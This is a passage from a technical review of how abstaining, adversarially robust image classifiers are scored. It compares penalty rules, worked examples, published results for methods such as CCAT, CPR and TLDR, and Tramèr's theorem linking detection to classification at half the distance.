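There is no agreed way to set the price. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from a mistake, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer announcing a target, even an arbitrary one, to leaving the scoring rule unstated. This makes a test fair to the models, but it does not make the result relevant to a particular user. For example, a test that sets the price of each abstention at one half is of little use to a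 hospital that can ask for a second scan with little loss.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. The 2026 paper on language models gives the example of a made-up meaning for an acronym, which does less harm than a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. The formulas in this section give both a penalty of 1. For a sign reader, mistaking "60" for "80" is more dangerous than mistaking it for "50", so no single ratio of abstention penalty to mistake penalty suits every sign.

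Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose a price but may not produce a ranking. If the curves of two classifiers cross, each is better at some prices. A tester can still report the price at which the ranking changes, such as 0.22 for the two classifiers at the start of this section. Users then only have to decide whether their own price is above or below it, which is much easier than choosing an exact figure.

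### When many abstentions arrive at once

Total robust loss sums the loss on each input separately, so the four-hundredth abstention of the day adds as much as the first. This is realistic if the fallback can always handle another case. It is unrealistic for the human reviewers discussed earlier, whom an attacker can swamp by forcing abstentions.

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, and a team can review 50 abstentions a day at a loss of 0.1 each. Any abstention the team can't reach does as much harm as a wrong answer. On a day with 40 abstentions, the total loss is 4. If an attacker forces 400, the 50 reviewed cases add 5 and the other 350 add 350, for a total of 355. A fixed price of 0.1 per abstention would give a total of 40, about a ninth of the actual loss.

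A tester could raise the penalty for each abstention to account for this, but the right penalty would depend on how many inputs the attacker can reach and how quickly, and a perturbation budget limits neither. Operators who know their fallback's capacity would learn more from the highest abstention rate an attacker can cause.

### Distance as a measure of harm

A penalty that falls with distance assumes that abstaining does less harm when the attacker has changed the input more, which is often false. A small white sticker on a dark part of a road sign changes a few pixels by almost the whole range from 0 to 255, so the L∞ distance, which measures the largest change to any one value, is close to its maximum. If the budget allowed such a change, the penalty for abstaining would be almost zero, although any driver could still read the sign. The driver needs to know the speed limit just as much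 whether the sticker is white or a less conspicuous grey.

The price of an abstention also depends on the attack budget, which the user never sees. If an attacker changes a digit by 0.2, the price under the linear ramp is one third when the budget is 0.3 but one half when it is 0.4, although the image, the classifier's response and the consequences for the user are the same. If people can still recognise every image within the budget, there is little reason to let the price fall to 0, even for the largest permitted change.

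Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and suggest that future work could let the price depend on the input as well as the distance. A tester could then set a higher price for abstaining on a stop sign than on a parking sign, or ask people which altered images they can still read. That would bring the price closer to the actual harm, but the tester would have to justify many prices instead of one.

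### Owners who profit from abstaining

All these prices assume that the system's owner wants it to answer. But sometimes an abstention benefits the owner and harms someone else. A lender that doesn't want to serve a certain neighbourhood could build a model that reports low confidence for applicants from there. The model would never refuse them a loan, but it would keep sending their applications to a slow manual review, which the lender could present as caution.

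In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) shows that a model's owner can manipulate its confidence to deny people a service. His method, Mirage, trains the model to be artificially uncertain about a chosen set of inputs while its accuracy remains high. He also warns that someone can manipulate confidence to hide errors.

Averaging the price over all applicants would barely reveal the abuse. If the targeted applicants make up 2% of the total and the price of an abstention is 0.2, declining all of them adds at most 0.004 to the average loss. In their ethics statement, Kato and colleagues mention the related risk that a classifier may treat a group unfairly by abstaining on its members. A tester can check for this by calculating the loss separately for each group, with a price that reflects the harm an abstention does to the applicant.

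Rabanser's defence, Confidential Guardian, checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on a set of reference data. If a model reports 60% confidence on a group of inputs but gets 95% of them right, its reported confidence is probably artificially low. The owner also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets an auditor verify the result without seeing the model's internals. The audit cannot detect false uncertainty about people whom the reference set leaves out. Rabanser tests this weakness by removing more and more of the targeted inputs from the reference set.

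## How much the rule changes the measured failure rate

Changing only the scoring rule can double a classifier's measured failure rate. An invented example with 100 images shows why. Some of the differences in published tests are even larger.

### One hundred images under every rule

Suppose a classifier with a confidence threshold responds to 100 test images as follows.

| Images | Response to the clean image | Worst an attacker can cause |
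|---|---|---|
| 20 | Correct | Still correct |
| 40 | Correct | Abstention, never a wrong answer |
| 30 | Correct | Accepted wrong answer |
| 5 | Wrong | Already wrong |
| 2 | Abstention | Accepted wrong answer |
| 3 | Abstention | Abstention |

A second classifier never abstains. It labels 88 of the images correctly when they are clean and 50 correctly under every attack. The next table scores both classifiers, assuming the attacker causes a wrong answer wherever possible and otherwise forces an abstention if possible. For the step price, we also assume that the attacker can force 25 of the 40 abstentions with changes of at most 5% of the budget.

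| Measure | Calculation for the abstaining classifier | Abstaining | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error | (40 + 30 + 5 + 2 + 3) ÷ 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Robust error with detection | (30 + 5 + 2 + 3) ÷ 100 | 40% | 50% |
| Natural error | (5 + 2 + 3) ÷ 100 | 10% | 12% |
| Adversarial error | (30 + 5 + 2) ÷ 100 | 37% | 50% |
| Thresholded robust error (CCAT's ratio) | 37 ÷ 97 | 38.1% | 50% |
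| Selective risk under attack | 37 ÷ 57 | 64.9% | 50% |
| Average loss, fixed price of 0.3 | 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.43 | 0.499 | 0.50 |
| Total robust loss, step price at 5% of the budget | 0.40 + 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Standard robust error is 40 points higher than robust error with detection. The whole gap comes from the 40 images on which the attacker can force an abstention but not a wrong answer.

Robust error with detection is 3 points higher than adversarial error because the classifier always declines three images, which counts as an error when they are clean but not when they are attacked. Natural error and adversarial error add up to 47% rather than 40% because seven images fail on both measures and are counted twice.

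CCAT's ratio and selective risk both have 37 wrong answers in the numerator. The ratio's denominator is 97, because it excludes only the three images that the classifier declines in every version. Selective risk also excludes the 40 forced abstentions, so its denominator is the 57 images answered (57% coverage). If the attacker sent those 40 images unaltered, selective risk would fall to 38.1%, the same as the ratio.

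With a fixed penalty, all 43 abstentions add to the loss, including the three on clean images that the attacker could not turn into mistakes. The loss is 0.37 if abstentions carry no penalty and 0.80 if they are penalized as much as errors. With the step penalty, the loss depends on the size of the perturbations that forced the other 40 abstentions. It would be 0.40 if none of those perturbations were at most 5% of the budget, and 0.80 if all of them were. No other measure in the table depends on distance in this way.

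The abstaining classifier does better on five of the eight lines and worse on standard robust error, selective risk and the step penalty. With a fixed penalty of 0.3 per abstention, the two classifiers are almost level, and the always-answering classifier does better above 0.302. The ranking depends on the rule because the abstaining classifier gives fewer wrong answers under attack (37 against 50) but also far fewer right ones (20 against 50).

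These calculations rescore a fixed classifier. If a designer trains a new classifier for each abstention penalty, its behaviour changes too. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) found that a higher penalty made its classifiers abstain less and raised their measured error. Results at two penalties may therefore describe two different classifiers.

### Five published methods under a step price

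Chen and colleagues tested their own defence alongside five existing methods. Two of these are plain adversarial training and TRADES, each with a confidence threshold added. The others are CCAT; Pang and colleagues' method, which estimates the true-class score; and RCD, which has an extra output class for suspicious inputs.

Each cell in the table gives the loss under three rules for when an abstention counts as an error. The first rule counts abstentions as errors only on clean images, so its loss equals robust error with detection. The second also counts them on images changed by up to 5% of the attack budget, and the third on images changed by up to 10%.

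| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | SVHN, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.084, 0.085, 0.085 | 0.539, 0.539, 0.539 | 0.500, 0.501, 0.501 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| TRADES | 0.060, 0.061, 0.061 | 0.471, 0.472, 0.472 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.088, 0.088, 0.089 | 0.552, 0.552, 0.552 | 0.512, 0.513, 0.513 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
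| RCD | 0.135, 0.135, 0.135 | 0.662, 0.662, 0.662 | 0.533, 0.533, 0.533 | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 |
| CCAT | 0.168, 0.926, 1.000 | 0.547, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.723, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.245, 0.994, 1.000 |

Chen and colleagues measured robustness on 1,000 images from each dataset, so a difference of 0.001 in the failure rate is one image. On MNIST at the smaller budget, counting abstentions as failures when the image is changed by up to 5% of the budget raises TRADES's failures from 60 to 61 and CCAT's from 168 to 926.

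The changes involved are small. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 5% of the budget is about 4 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. At ε = 0.4, it is 0.02, and with changes of up to that size, CCAT abstains on at least one version of 99.30% of the digits. Those abstentions account for 993 of its 994 failures at that point. On the remaining digit, CCAT gives a wrong answer without abstaining for at least one change within the budget.

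On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is 0.4 of a step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker who has to send such a file must change a colour value by at least one whole step, or 12.5% of the budget. CCAT would probably do no better against this attacker, because its loss is still 1.000 when the limit is 15% of the budget, which allows a whole step.

### Why CCAT moves and the others do not

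CCAT's training formula, given earlier, lowers the target for the correct class to 91% at 1% of the budget and 64% at 5%. Stutz and colleagues report a confidence threshold of about 60% for CCAT on SVHN. The target falls below this threshold at 5.7% of the budget, so a network that learned its targets perfectly would start abstaining at that point.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this calculation well. On SVHN, CCAT's loss is 0.547 when only clean abstentions count, 0.629 when the limit is 1% of the budget and 1.000 when it is 5%. The loss rises slightly earlier than the formula predicts, which is unsurprising for two reasons. Chen and colleagues must have used a stricter threshold than Stutz and colleagues, because they let the classifier decline about 5% of the clean images it would get right, rather than 1%. They also used an attack that searches for the change that lowers confidence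 fastest.

Adversarial training teaches the network to assign 100% probability to the correct class for every perturbation within the attack budget. The network stays confident and correct where this training works, but it is often confident in a wrong class where the training fails, so those errors pass the threshold. On CIFAR-10, adding the threshold reduced robust error with detection by only 2.4 percentage points, from 52.4% to 50.0%. Most of the remaining failures are wrong answers or failures on clean images, which every column of the table counts.

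On MNIST at ε = 0.3, an attacker can force CCAT to abstain, but not to give a wrong answer, on about 83% of the test images. In nearly all of these cases, the input that forces the abstention lies close to the clean image. The adversarially trained network has almost no such cases near the clean image.

The abstention rate on clean images does not predict which network's failure rate will change more with the scoring rule. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network declined 13.00% of clean images and CCAT only 9.12%, yet the rule changes CCAT's failure rate more.

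RCD's results stay the same simply because it hardly abstains. It declined no clean images on MNIST or SVHN and 2.07% on CIFAR-10, and its loss is the same to three decimal places under every abstention penalty that Chen and colleagues tried. A stable score can therefore mean either that a classifier abstains sensibly or that its option to abstain has almost no effect.

TRADES is also less stable than the table suggests, because the table stops at 10% of the budget and the abstentions forced on TRADES are farther from the clean image. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, its loss is 0.095 under a linear ramp penalty for abstaining, which averages the whole curve of robust error. The curve is still at 0.063 a fifth of the way through the budget, so it must rise later. The average implies a standard robust error between 10% and 20%, compared with 6.0% under the lenient rule, so a strict tester would report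 at least one and a half times as many failures for TRADES too.

### Where the ranking changes

On CIFAR-10, and on MNIST at ε = 0.3, CCAT ranks last under all three versions of the step price, though how far behind it is varies. On SVHN, it ranks third of the five when only clean abstentions count, fourth when the limit is 1% of the budget, and last when the limit is 5%.

The largest reversal is on MNIST at ε = 0.4, a larger budget than the one used in training. Under the lenient rule, CCAT fails on 24.5% of the digits, while every other method in the table fails on all of them. With the limit at 10% of the budget, all five methods have a loss of 1.000.

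The second result hides a potentially important difference. An attacker can get an accepted wrong answer from CCAT on at most 24.5% of the digits, but on nearly every digit from the other four. If each abstention counted as 0.3 of an error, CCAT's loss would be at most 0.47 and theirs would be close to 1. At this budget, CCAT is clearly the best of the five for a user with a working fallback, though none of them would help a user who needs the digit read.

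The ranking of two methods other than CCAT also reverses. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Pang and colleagues' method has a loss of 0.088 under the lenient rule, compared with 0.135 for RCD. With a linear ramp penalty, the gap nearly closes, to 0.131 against 0.135. The average implies that Pang and colleagues' method has a standard robust error of at least 14%, while RCD's stays at about 13.5%, so a tester who counts every abstention as an error would rank RCD first.

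Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small gaps like this one could change with another training run. The increase in CCAT's failures from 168 to 926 is far too large to come from variation between training runs.

### Crediting a detector for every alarm

The rule can have just as large an effect when abstentions come from a separate detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Small additional networks are trained, only on clean images, to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last. A second test transforms the image slightly and measures whether the network's answer changes more than its internal values do. The system flags the image as altered if the combined score is above a threshold.

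In one evaluation, the system's robust accuracy was defined as the share of altered images that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags. By this definition, the detector raised the robust accuracy of three adversarially trained classifiers under an adaptive attack from 6.84% to 77.44%, from 12.71% to 74.57% and from 55.88% to 83.08%.

Yun and colleagues also report the share of altered images that the detector flagged. Subtracting it from the system's robust accuracy gives the share of images that were classified correctly and not flagged, the only ones for which a user gets a right answer. The last two rows of the table come from this subtraction.

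| Result on altered images | First classifier | Second classifier | Third classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the detector | 6.84% | 12.71% | 55.88% |
| Flagged | 72.13% | 63.74% | 73.03% |
| Correct or flagged | 77.44% | 74.57% | 83.08% |
| Correct and not flagged | 5.31% | 10.83% | 10.05% |
| Error rate among unflagged images | 80.9% | 70.1% | 62.7% |

For the third classifier, the detector raises accuracy by 27 points if flagged images count as successes and lowers it by 46 points if they count as errors. The 46-point drop may be an underestimate, because an attacker who wanted images flagged could presumably cause more alarms than one trying to avoid them.

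Leaving flagged images out of the count also makes the third classifier look worse. Its error rate rises from 44.1% without the detector to 62.7% among the images the detector doesn't flag. The detector looks for signs of alteration, and an altered image can still get the right label. It flagged 82% of the altered images that this classifier labelled correctly, but only 62% of those it got wrong.

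If each abstention carries a fixed penalty, the detector reduces the third classifier's average loss only when that penalty is below about 0.37. It reduces the first two classifiers' average loss at almost any penalty below 1, because they gave few correct answers that the detector could turn into abstentions.

### Whether false alarms count

False alarms on clean images do not affect any of these robust accuracies. Yun and colleagues count them separately, in the system's clean accuracy, which is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector does not flag. They give no false-alarm rate or clean accuracy beside the results for the three adversarially trained classifiers, so the results do not show how much clean accuracy is lost for the gain of up to 71 points.

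Another of their experiments does show the downside. It uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly labels 92.49% of clean images but none of the images altered by PGD, an attack run here without taking the detector into account.

| False-alarm rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, alarms credited |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.70% | 99.27% |
| 10% | 84.73% | 99.68% |
| 25% | 71.71% | 99.92% |
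| 50% | 48.70% | 99.95% |

The setting that flags 50% of clean images has the best robust accuracy. Robust error with detection, which combines the two columns, reverses the order of the settings. Against this attack, it is about 12% at the 5% setting and 51% at the 50% setting.

Yun and colleagues suggest weighting the two accuracies by p, the share of inputs that an attacker has altered:

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy

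The other measures assume that an attacker can reach every input, a situation few operators face. Yun and colleagues apply the formula to FGSM, a quick attack that alters an image in a single step. If half the inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is about 59% without the detector and 91% with it, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 1% are attacks, overall accuracy is 91.8% without the detector and at most 91.6% with it, at any setting they list. At their lowest false-alarm rate, 1%, the detector improves overall accuracy once attacks exceed about 1.6% of the inputs.

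## Whether the option to abstain makes a classifier more robust

Not counting abstentions on altered inputs as errors can raise a classifier's score but never lower it. A higher score may mean that the option to abstain makes the classifier harder to fool, or only that the test is easier. Tramèr proved a theorem that helps distinguish these explanations. Under the lenient rule, which allows abstentions on altered inputs but not on clean ones, a score at distance ε is roughly equivalent to the same score at ε/2 for a classifier that always answers.

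Tramèr illustrates his theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers and has a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255. Defence B can abstain and has a robust accuracy of 90% under the lenient rule at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data at the time reached about 79% at that budget. They would find the second harder to judge. By the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for computing time.

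### From an abstaining classifier to one that always answers

Suppose a classifier g can abstain. Its error on clean inputs is a, with abstentions counted as errors, and its robust error with detection at distance ε is b. Tramèr uses g to build a classifier h that always answers. To label an input z, h takes these steps:

1. Run g on z. If g answers, return that answer.
2. If g abstains, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that g answers, and return g's answer there.
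3. If g abstains on all of them, return a class at random.

The clean error of h is at most a, because h repeats every answer g gives. Its standard robust error at distance ε/2 is at most b.

Take an image x on which g succeeds under the lenient rule. It gives x the correct label y, and it gives every image within ε of x either y or an abstention. An attacker now changes x into z, at most ε/2 away. If g answers z, the answer is y. If g abstains, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and g answers it. The search may find a different image w first, but

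d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so w is also within ε of x, and g's answer there must be y. The first step in this line is the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. So h labels every version of x within ε/2 correctly, and it can fail only on inputs where g fails too.

Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets a string that is neither 000 nor 111, such as 011, and can tell that something went wrong. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearer of 000 and 111, which works only if at most one digit flipped. In general, a code that can detect k errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's version, clean images correspond to the valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to the flipped digits.

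### The reverse construction and its loss of clean accuracy

The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose a classifier h always answers and has a standard robust error of b at distance ε/2. We can build a classifier g that returns h's answer for an input if h gives the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of it, and abstains otherwise. Then g's robust error with detection at distance ε is at most b.

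To see why, suppose h is right everywhere within ε/2 of x. Then g answers x correctly. If g gave a wrong answer for some z within ε of x, h would have to give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of z, including the image halfway between x and z. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where h is always right. (Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof needs a halfway point. The usual image distances provide one, apart from the rounding of colour values.)

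Unlike the first construction, Tramèr's does not preserve clean accuracy. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 classifier has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr's construction would turn it into an abstaining classifier with 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255 under the lenient rule, but clean accuracy would also drop to 73.71%. Out of 100 clean photographs, the new classifier would abstain on about 20 that the original labels correctly.

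Checking every image within ε/2 is impossible in practice, but a certifier can replace the search, as in Leino and colleagues' network, described earlier. That network certifies 58.4% of images correctly at a distance of 36/255, and for those images the halfway argument rules out accepted wrong answers at up to 72/255.

### Where the equivalence stops

The classifier h is far too slow to use, since nobody can reliably carry out the search in step 2 for a large neural network. A critic could therefore accept the theorem but think it matters little, because a good abstaining classifier would imply only that a good but impractical classifier exists. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by using slower computation. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but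 makes errors on new ones. His construction needs no additional training data. He admits that the question is open, and he calls the two tasks nearly equivalent only if computing time is ignored.

Later work on computing power gives Tramèr some indirect support. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network, now first in RobustBench, beat the previous record by about 3 points. Training it took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The curves level off near 90%, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. The support is indirect because all this computation goes into training,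 whereas Tramèr's h uses its extra computation at inference.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed attacked images to people in a small study, and human accuracy was near 90% too. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fit, so abstaining is reasonable on some images even at 8/255.

Any upper limit on classifiers' robust accuracy that holds regardless of computing time also applies to abstaining classifiers at twice the distance. If no classifier can exceed 90% at 8/255, no abstaining classifier can exceed 90% at 16/255 under the lenient rule. A proof by Tsipras and others that high clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy on certain tasks carries over in the same way. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance for abstaining classifiers as half the original, but his theorem implies double.) Proofs that a robust classifier exists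 but takes too long to find do not carry over.

The theorem's proof also requires a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. Testers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure violates the inequality. One small patch can turn image x into z, and another in the opposite corner can turn z into w, but no small patch can turn x directly into w. The theorem therefore does not apply to patch attacks measured this way, such as stickers on a speed-limit sign.

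### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. He took 14 defences that detect altered inputs, worked out the lenient score each one claimed at distance ε, and compared it with the best known classifier at ε/2. Many of the papers gave only error rates for the detector, so he combined them:

robust error with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error

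The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of altered inputs it misses. Some inputs fail in more than one of the three ways, so adding the rates counts them more than once, and the real claim may be stronger than the bound implies.

A detector that Raghuram and others published in 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 4. These add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier had 10%. A 2019 detector by Miller and others implied 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%.

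In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for the nine that beat the best known classifier by more than 10 points, but the other three beat it by only 2 to 7. None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in ordinary classification, so either their designers had made one without realizing it or the detectors were weaker than they seemed. Later attacks broke many of the detectors, and most had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

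Raghuram and others also tested handwritten digits, with a budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8 that no detector should flag, so the claimed robust accuracy of at least 74% was not credible even without the theorem.

Classifiers have improved since the audit, but some of the old claims would still imply record robust accuracy. Lee and others claimed at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 for a 2018 detector, and Li and others claimed at least 80% at 26/255 for a 2019 defence. These claims imply classifiers with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so both classifiers would also reach at least 80% at 8/255, where the best result in RobustBench is 73.71%. The same check cannot be applied to the 83.08% that Yun and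 colleagues reported for their layer-based detector, because that figure leaves out false alarms.

### Certified results

Certified results rest on proofs, so weak attacks cannot inflate them. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and others with RCD, the certified abstaining classifier by Sheikholeslami and others described in the previous section. Both used CIFAR-10.

| Always answering | Able to abstain, at twice the budget |
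|---|---|
| 39% at 4/255 | 37% at 8/255 |
| 33% at 8/255 | 32% at 16/255 |

The pairs agree to within 2 points, as the theorem would suggest, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only two pairs, and a large gap between the columns would not have been surprising. Tramèr notes that slow computation certainly helps with certification, since a program with unlimited time could check every permitted image.

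In the table, the certified score at a budget of 8/255 is 33% without abstention and 37% with it. The option to abstain therefore adds 4 points if abstentions on altered images carry no penalty.

### Abstaining when nearby predictions disagree

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about abstention. They compare classifiers at the same budget and charge for abstentions on slightly altered inputs, which Tramèr's measure leaves free. Their Theorem 1 starts from any classifier f* that always answers and makes it abstain on every input within δε of a boundary between classes. The number δ, from 0 to 1, sets the width of this band as a share of the budget. For the curve of robust error s(α), which counts abstentions as errors only for changes of up to αε,

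s(α) ≤ standard robust error of f* at distance ε′, where ε′ is the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε

An attacker can get a wrong answer accepted only on inputs within (1 − δ)ε of the boundary, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's similar design. The attacker can force an abstention by moving an input to within δε of the boundary, so a change of αε is enough for inputs up to (α + δ)ε away.

The table gives ε′ as a multiple of the budget. Smaller is better, because f* makes fewer errors at shorter distances.

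| Abstentions count up to | No band (δ = 0) | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 25% of the budget | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% of the budget | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 75% of the budget | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| The whole budget | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The entry of 0.5 in the first row is Tramèr's reverse construction. A band that wide gives the best lenient score, but its guarantee becomes worse than that of f* once abstentions count as failures on changes larger than half the budget. With the narrower band, the guarantee is better than that of f* until abstentions count as failures on changes as large as 75% of the budget. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no classifier can beat it on some simple data. Protecting against large changes therefore sometimes requires abstaining on smaller ones.

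In a favourable case, abstaining helps a lot with little downside. Suppose f* makes no mistakes on clean images, and every image lies between 0.75ε and ε from the boundary. An attacker who can change each image by up to ε can fool f* on all of them. With δ at 0.25, the abstaining classifier never gives a wrong answer under such an attack, and it still answers correctly after any change of up to half that size.

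Chen and colleagues turned this into a defence called CPR, for consistent prediction-based rejection. The system labels the image, then runs a short attack on it, looking within a small radius for a change that alters the label. If it finds one, it abstains. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.0055, about 1.4 steps of colour value. At that radius, the system abstained on about 5% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. The attack takes ten steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the system answers much more slowly.

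Under attacks designed against it, CPR had a loss of 0.429 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the lenient rule, compared with 0.500 for the best older method. At 16/255, twice the budget used in training, CPR's loss was 0.781, compared with 0.849. In both cases, CPR's loss stayed the same to three decimal places when abstentions on perturbations of up to 10% of the budget also counted as errors, so CPR avoids CCAT's main weakness.

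The trade-off is extreme for handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fool the adversarially trained network on every digit. CPR, used here with a radius of 0.1, requires the attacker to get 0.1 past the boundary. That leaves only 0.3 for reaching the boundary, which is the budget the network was trained to withstand. CPR reduced the loss under the lenient rule from 1.000 to 0.096.

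The same radius helps an attacker who wants to cause abstentions. With a budget of 0.3, that attacker only needs to get within 0.1 of the boundary, so the network is as vulnerable as it would be to a budget of 0.4 without CPR. When the base network was trained with TRADES, CPR's robust accuracy at 0.3 was about 96% under the lenient rule and at most 0.4% when every abstention counted as an error.

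On CIFAR-10 the trade-off was smaller. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network fails on 52.4% of images at 8/255 when it always answers. With CPR, it fails on 43.3% under the lenient rule and at least 55.6% under the strict one. Abstention therefore makes the system meaningfully harder to fool for a user with a good fallback, who sees about 9 fewer failures per 100 images. A user without one sees at least 3 more.

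### Retraining on the test batch

Tramèr's theorem assumes a fixed classifier that h can query any number of times. It therefore does not cover transductive systems, which retrain on the inputs they are about to label. Goldwasser and colleagues' method, described earlier, combines transduction with abstention.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, combine transduction with a version of Tramèr's reverse construction. They prove a guarantee for two-class problems in which some classifier in the chosen set makes no errors within two thirds of the attack budget. The earlier guarantee for transduction without abstention needs a classifier with no errors within twice the budget. If the best classifier tolerates changes of up to 2 units, the older method can handle attacks of size 1 and theirs can handle attacks of size 3. However, their method may return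 no classifier unless the older, stricter condition holds.

The practical version, TLDR, adversarially trains a network on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test batch together. Much like CPR, it then abstains when a short attack within a small radius changes the predicted label. Under the lenient rule at 8/255, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100. The top-ranked classifiers that always answer score 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and, on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, 42.66%. Goldwasser and colleagues' method has strong theoretical guarantees but scored only 14.5% on CIFAR-10 in the same study.

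Most of the gain seems to come from abstention. An earlier version of the work, *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023), gives results for a smaller network with each part removed in turn. The full method scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.5% without training on the test batch and 51.6% without abstention.

The attacker was also at a disadvantage because the system retrains with secret random choices after the batch arrives, so the attacker has to test attacks on copies. When the attacker could directly attack an adversarially trained network of the same kind that could abstain, robust accuracy was 63.4%. The gap between that and 72.5% probably comes from hiding the final network, which has nothing to do with abstention.

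In the 2023 version, Palumbo and colleagues were reassured by Tramèr's check because 73.9% was below the 79% that the best 2021 classifier achieved at 4/255. The later 81.6% is above that figure, but it may still be below what today's best classifier achieves at 4/255, which must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on clean images. Few systems could use the method, because it needs a new round of training for every batch, and Palumbo and colleagues recommend batches about as large as the training set. A sign reader in a moving car, for example, has to classify images one at a time.

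### A faster certified detector

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider Tramèr's construction too computationally demanding to deploy and replace its search with a threshold on the margin, the lead of the top class over the runner-up. When the classifier gets a clean image right, every wrong class scores below the correct one. If no score can change faster than a known rate L, changing the image by ε can put a wrong class ahead by at most a fixed multiple of L × ε. A system that abstains whenever the margin is no larger than that multiple therefore catches every successful attack of size up to ε, whatever method the attacker used.

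For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a value of L low enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input by comparing the input with a slightly altered copy, and the guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detectors caught every successful attack the researchers tried, and the proof covered 62% to 82% of those attacks.

A clean image gets an answer only if its margin exceeds the threshold, and on an ordinary network few do. At a straight-line distance of 0.5, one of the detectors flagged 93.6% of clean images. Under the lenient rule, that system fails on more than nine inputs in ten even though it misses no attack. Adversarial training of the underlying network cut false alarms to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This fits Tramèr's result well, since the detector came close to being usable only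 once the underlying classifier was robust. At the much smaller distance of 0.1, the detector caught every attack with 3.6% false alarms on a different network without adversarial training.

### Comparing a score with abstention to one without

Comparing a lenient score at ε with the best always-answering score at the same ε is the wrong way to measure progress. Palumbo and colleagues' tests of abstention without transduction show how misleading this comparison can be. The table gives robust accuracy, with abstentions on altered images excused in the last column.

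| Network and images | Always answering, 8/255 | Always answering, 4/255 | Able to abstain, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

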